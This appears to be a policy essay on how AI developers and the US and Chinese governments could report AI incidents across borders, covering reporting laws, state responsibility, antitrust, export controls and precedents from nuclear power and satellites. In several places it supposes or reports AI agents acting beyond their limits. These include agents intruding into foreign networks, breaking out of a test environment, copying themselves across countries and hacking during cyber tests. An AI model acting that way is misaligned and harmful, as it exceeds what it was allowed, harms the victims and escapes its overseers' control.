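A company's agents run on servers that it owns or rents, and its staff hold the records. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with several US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. According to OpenAI, the models read only public information and compromised nothing (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). An agent reading public pages looks much like any other visitor, so the agencies would have struggled to identify it without OpenAI's help. The US government would need even more help from the company to learn about an intrusion in China.

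The usual remedy is a legal duty to report, and Congress could impose one through Pentagon contracts. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a bill that would give large suppliers 72 hours to tell the Defense Department about anything that poses an acute national security risk. The bill would cover companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts if they have spent $1 billion on AI research in three years or use a model from a company that has. An AI agent out of control in a Chinese ministry's computer systems ought to qualify, although the bill's examples are mostly thefts and sabotage of the models themselves.

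In the House, Lori Trahan is reworking a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither bill is law. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which probably improves the chances of some federal reporting rule, though Trump could veto it.

### When does a state answer for a company?

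A company can promise to report its accidents, but it has no power to promise that its government won't retaliate or that the army won't use a similar model in an attack. Anthropic has been in a long dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its Claude models. The Vanguard USA notes that the Pentagon left Anthropic out when it announced agreements with eight other companies in May 2026. One American developer's usage policy should therefore give a Chinese official little reassurance. The remedy is for the government to make its own promise alongside the company's.

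International law also separates companies from states. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a private party's act counts as the state's own in a few cases, including these:

- The party exercises governmental powers that the law has given it, as a company running a prison does.
- It acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- The state later adopts the act as its own.

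The test for control is demanding. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States because nobody had shown that American officials controlled the operations that led to them. A Pentagon contract with OpenAI would not by itself make OpenAI's accidents acts of the United States. Adoption is easier to prove. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation, and the Court treated it as Iran's own act from then on. A government that tried to take advantage of a company's accident, as some of the models in Payne's war games did, could become responsible for it in the same way.

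A state can also be at fault for what it fails to do. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed 44 sailors. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. Lawyers use the term "due diligence" for the duty to take reasonable steps against such harm. If the US government knew that an American company's agent was operating out of control in a Chinese network and did nothing, China could argue that the United States had breached this duty.

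This duty depends on what the government knows, which gives a cautious government a reason to remain ignorant. Reporting laws and hotlines make that harder, since Washington can't claim ignorance after Beijing has called. States disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. The UN experts' norms of 2015 include a similar commitment but are voluntary. The United States and China could still agree that reporting a company's accident is not an admission of state responsibility. They would give up little by doing so, and their lawyers would have one less reason to delay a message.

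### Disclosure gives ammunition to regulators and plaintiffs

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Two weeks later, it sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents about safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*), and the FTC also intends to make senior executives testify. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested that developers should be liable for harm when the agents in their cyber tests hack someone.

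The companies' disclosures may not have caused the FTC's investigation. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that it began before OpenAI revealed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. But a company's lawyers will notice that investigators can use a candid account of an accident to decide which documents to demand.

Investors can punish disclosure as well. Equifax, an American credit bureau, lost about a third of its market value in the days after it revealed a large data breach in 2017. It later agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with the FTC and others.

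Let D be what an accident costs a company once it is public, P the extra cost of having hidden it, and q the chance that outsiders find out. Hiding it costs q(D + P) on average, so disclosure is cheaper when

q > D / (D + P).

If D is $100 million and P is $50 million, a company that cares only about money will disclose when it thinks the chance of discovery is above 67%. If the law reduced the cost to $20 million for companies that report promptly but left it unchanged for those that don't, the threshold would fall to 20/150, or about 13%.

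Raising the penalty for concealment also encourages honesty, especially when individuals are liable. In 2022 an American jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing an FTC investigation by concealing a new breach from the agency. An active investigation can therefore encourage companies to be honest about past accidents while making them more guarded about new ones.

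Aviation law offers a way to lower D without excusing negligence. Americans who sue an airline for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence, so they have to prove their case from other evidence. Congress could apply the same rule to reports written for the incident channel and also bar regulators from using them. Without such a rule, a company would have to wonder who reads its report. Ferguson also sits on the White House's new AI task force, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

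### Trade secrets

American law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The logs that would convince a foreign government may well contain such secrets. Shoker and colleagues did not resolve how companies could report accurately without giving up intellectual property or users' privacy.

The best precedent across a political divide comes from telecommunications. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, opened a centre in Banbury, England, where specialists with British security clearances could examine its source code without publishing it. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the staff, and from 2014 a board chaired by a senior British cyber security official oversaw the work.

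In 2019 the board reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering, but added that Britain's cyber security agency did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. An AI incident would call for this kind of finding, because it distinguished carelessness from malice and came from people with no reason to flatter Huawei. However, for years the centre struggled to confirm that the code it examined matched the software running in British networks. In 2020, after new American sanctions, the British government decided to remove Huawei's equipment from the country's 5G networks despite the inspections.

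An AI developer could offer a similar reading room after an accident. Examiners acceptable to both governments would read the logs on the company's premises and report only whether the logs matched the victim's traces and whether they contained an instruction to attack. A developer would probably accept this more readily than handing over the logs.

### Do antitrust laws forbid sharing?

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The antitrust risk is greatest when AI companies agree to slow development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could view such an agreement as competitors restricting output, and that existing legal protections for joint research apply only in part. A new lawsuit accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust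 & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors can coordinate on safety, but that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies fear it would entrench the largest developers. Ferguson called such requests "moat digging". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that OpenAI considers a waiver unnecessary and that, by mid-September, it had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

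*The "Safety" Cartel*, a post on the commentator's blog AI Central, raises a reasonable concern that companies that jointly decide when a model is safe enough to release can also decide when a smaller competitor may enter the market. But an incident notice contains information such as server addresses and stolen passwords, not prices or release dates.

US antitrust agencies accepted this distinction in a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, in which they treated properly designed exchanges of technical threat information as unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for AI, though not for agreements about the pace of development. Officials from both parties have said that real safety work needs no antitrust exemption. A company that is unsure about its plan can describe it to the Justice Department and ask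 whether the department would challenge it, a procedure known as business review.

Some uncertainty remains because the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). A separate bill from Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let the companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to copy their models. Yet the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included debate in mid-November over whether existing law was enough. New guidance modelled on the 2014 statement would settle most of the important questions about incident notices,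 and the agencies could issue it without Congress.

### Export controls and accusations of copying

American export rules can restrict incident reports as well as joint tests. An OpenAI engineer might need a licence to explain to a Chinese developer how an agent broke out of its test environment.

Export restrictions have already disrupted the sharing of incident information. In 2019 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association of people who handle cyber attacks, suspended Huawei after the US government restricted exports to the company. Huawei's staff lost access to some of the association's exchanges about malicious software, even though a flaw in Huawei's equipment could endanger networks in dozens of countries.

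The restrictions also kept American engineers away from technical standards meetings that Huawei attended. The US Commerce Department corrected this in 2020 with a rule that let American companies share certain technology with Huawei to develop standards. It could write a similar exception for incident notices, limited to what a victim needs to stop an intrusion and recognise its source. The change would be small and would not affect the ban on selling advanced chips.

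Mistrust between the companies is harder to fix. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai of copying American models on an industrial scale through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. They said this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Under the law of state responsibility, the government's awareness would not make the copying China's own act, though it could support a complaint that Beijing had failed to stop it.

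Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had begun working together by April against copying by Chinese companies. Their cooperation is thus partly directed at companies they might one day need to warn. An American security team that receives an urgent message from DeepSeek may well suspect an attempt to learn how its defences work.

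Settling the dispute over copying would take a long time. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) points out that the two governments would have to agree on what counts as improper distillation and how to gather evidence of it. Scott Bessent sensibly separated the subjects when he proposed an incident alert system and left out chip controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

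### Open-weight models may leave nobody to call

A company that runs its own model can read the logs, suspend an account or shut the model down, but it has none of these controls over copies of the weights that others have downloaded. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted one of Meta's Llama models into a tool for military intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called the use unauthorised, but it had no means of stopping the researchers.

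Suppose criminals in a third country run a Chinese open-weight model on rented servers in the Netherlands, and it breaks into an American hospital's computer network. Investigators may recognise the model from patterns in its behaviour and suspect China. But the Chinese government has no more information than the American government, and the Chinese developer can't see who is using its model.

The hospital's best contact is the company that rents out the servers, followed by the Dutch national response team. They can disconnect the machines and save a copy for examination. The developer can still help by explaining how the model behaves and which safeguards someone has removed. This approach won't work if the agent runs on a criminal's own computers or has copied itself to machines in several countries.

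The United States and China could state in advance that a model's origin is not evidence of who used it. China has more to gain from this because so many of its leading models are open-weight, but the Llama case shows that American developers could need the same protection. The statement would reduce false accusations based on a model's origin, but it would also give a state an excuse to use its rival's open-weight models for its own attacks, so investigators should treat the model as one clue among many.

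### How far can Washington and Beijing direct their companies?

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control.

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
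2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Under the accord, reports go no further than the company's board. The government doesn't appoint the auditors, and the accord doesn't prescribe a single testing method. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord would be more useful as a confidence-building measure if the signatories also promised to tell the White House at once when an agent enters a foreign system.

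The US government also has considerable informal power over companies. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 over a scandal. The board announced that it did not intend to bring him back, but it reinstated him within a week, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors, as Lau and colleagues recount. A president who can do that can presumably get a company to take a call during a crisis. But this kind of pressure works only if the president has heard about the problem and is interested in it.

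Beijing has more direct control over its companies. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that companies around the world use. Alibaba told the American foundation that maintains it, which is normal practice among security researchers. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry. Chinese developers have probably learned to inform their own government first, and may now hesitate to warn foreigners.

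Chinese companies don't always obey regulators, however. Didi, a ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York in 2021 although Chinese regulators had urged it to wait. The regulators had its apps removed from Chinese app stores within days and later fined it about $1.2 billion. But the punishment came after the listing, and such heavy penalties may also give companies a reason to hide their mistakes.

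The Chinese government can make firmer promises than the US government about what its companies will do, but its control over them makes other governments less willing to believe that a Chinese company's intrusion was an accident. The US government can more plausibly blame a private company for an intrusion, but it can promise less about how companies will behave. American officials should therefore not commit to notifying the Chinese government of every serious accident until a law allows them to do so.

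### Nuclear operators, banks and satellites

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Soviet authorities did not tell the world until two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Governments responded within months by adopting a convention that requires states to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders.

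The companies and agencies that run nuclear plants responded separately. In May 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Its members send one another reports of accidents and near misses. They also review one another's plants. A team of engineers from other operators spends a few weeks on site and gives the plant's managers a confidential report. The association has no power to fine or close a plant.

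Operators accept this because an accident anywhere damages all of them. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the association's American forerunner *Hostages of Each Other*. Operators also rarely compete across borders, so a French plant has little risk of losing customers by hosting a Russian engineer. OpenAI and DeepSeek share the risk of a public backlash, but they compete for the same users, and a visiting engineer could leave with knowledge worth billions of dollars.

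The confidential reviews also have weaknesses. The owner of Japan's Fukushima plant was a member before the 2011 disaster, but reviews at that time concentrated on how staff operated a plant and paid much less attention to its design or to severe accidents. Because the reports were confidential, outsiders could not have pressed the owner to act on them. After the disaster, members agreed to more frequent reviews with a wider scope. AI developers could copy the exchange of accident reports more easily than the review visits.

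American industries share warnings about cyber attacks through information sharing and analysis centres, which the Clinton administration encouraged in 1998. A bank that suffers an attack can tell the financial sector's centre, which can remove the bank's name and alert other members. A 2015 law protects companies from liability and antitrust claims when they share such information in the prescribed way. That protection lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025 before Congress renewed it for a short period. The centres are good at warning their members, but the Chinese government couldn't use an anonymous warning to identify whose AI agent was in its network.

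Satellites are the closest parallel to a private American AI system that alarms the Chinese government. In December 2021, China complained to the UN that its space station had twice moved that year to avoid SpaceX's Starlink satellites. It cited the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to supervise it, so China didn't have to prove that the US government controlled SpaceX.

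The treaty settled who was responsible, but the two governments disagreed about whether China had tried to make contact. The United States replied that the risk of collision had been too low to justify an emergency notice, and that it knew of no Chinese attempt to contact American officials or SpaceX. China's foreign ministry then said that Chinese officials had sent several emails and received no answer. Both accounts could be true if the emails went to an address that nobody checked.

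In 2019 the European Space Agency moved a satellite out of the way of one of SpaceX's Starlink satellites after the risk of collision had risen. SpaceX said its staff hadn't seen the latest warnings because of a fault in its paging system. Europe had no reason to suspect an attack, so nothing worse followed. An AI company's emergency contact should answer test messages regularly, as the duty officers on a government hotline do.

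Contact about satellites has since improved somewhat. In October 2025 a NASA official reported that China's space agency had, for the first time, warned NASA of a possible collision and offered to move its own satellite.

### Three ways to route a warning

Shoker and colleagues note that either companies or governments could carry out many of the measures on their list. There are three basic designs for sharing news of an accident.

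| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company tells its government, which calls its counterpart | A government can say whether it ordered the act | Each step takes time, and the company may fear its own regulators | The nuclear accident convention of 1986 |
| The companies, or the company and its victim, talk directly | Technicians can stop the intrusion quickly | Nobody in the conversation can speak for a state | SpaceX and the European Space Agency |
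| A neutral body receives reports and examines evidence | Neither side has to trust the other's experts | Both governments must agree on the body and give it access | The nuclear operators' association |

The first design is the only one that addresses the main fear, which is that a government ordered the intrusion. It also avoids most of the trouble with export controls, since officials can decide what to pass on. But a message can get stuck, as Norway's notice of its rocket launch did in Moscow in 1995. Suppose that a warning passes from the company to Washington, from Washington to Beijing and from Beijing to the victim, and that each step works nine times in ten. The whole chain works

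0.9³ ≈ 73%

of the time, compared with 90% for one direct message. If the company uses both routes and they fail independently, at least one warning arrives in

1 − (0.27 × 0.10) ≈ 97%

of cases. Direct contact is therefore a useful addition to a government channel.

The two governments would have to permit direct contact in advance. Washington would need to grant the export exception, and Beijing would need to assure its companies that they won't be punished, as Alibaba was, for warning a foreigner. A company could copy its own government into every message. To limit the risk of spying, the first message could contain only the affected addresses and a telephone number, which the recipient would check against a list the governments had exchanged.

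A neutral body is better suited to handling disputed evidence than urgent warnings. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. The Soviets secretly recovered the flight recorders and hid them for years. Boris Yeltsin's government gave them to the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, whose investigators concluded in 1993 that the Soviet air defences had assumed the airliner was an American spy plane. Both Moscow and Washington could accept the agency's reading of the tapes, but it had to wait a decade to receive them. An AI examiner would have the same problem unless developers had agreed beforehand to preserve their logs and release them within days.

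Creating such a body would probably take years, and the United States and China have not agreed on a candidate. Each country could begin by naming a few technical experts from third countries whom it would accept as examiners after an accident. If at least one expert appeared on both lists, a company would know whom to let into its reading room.
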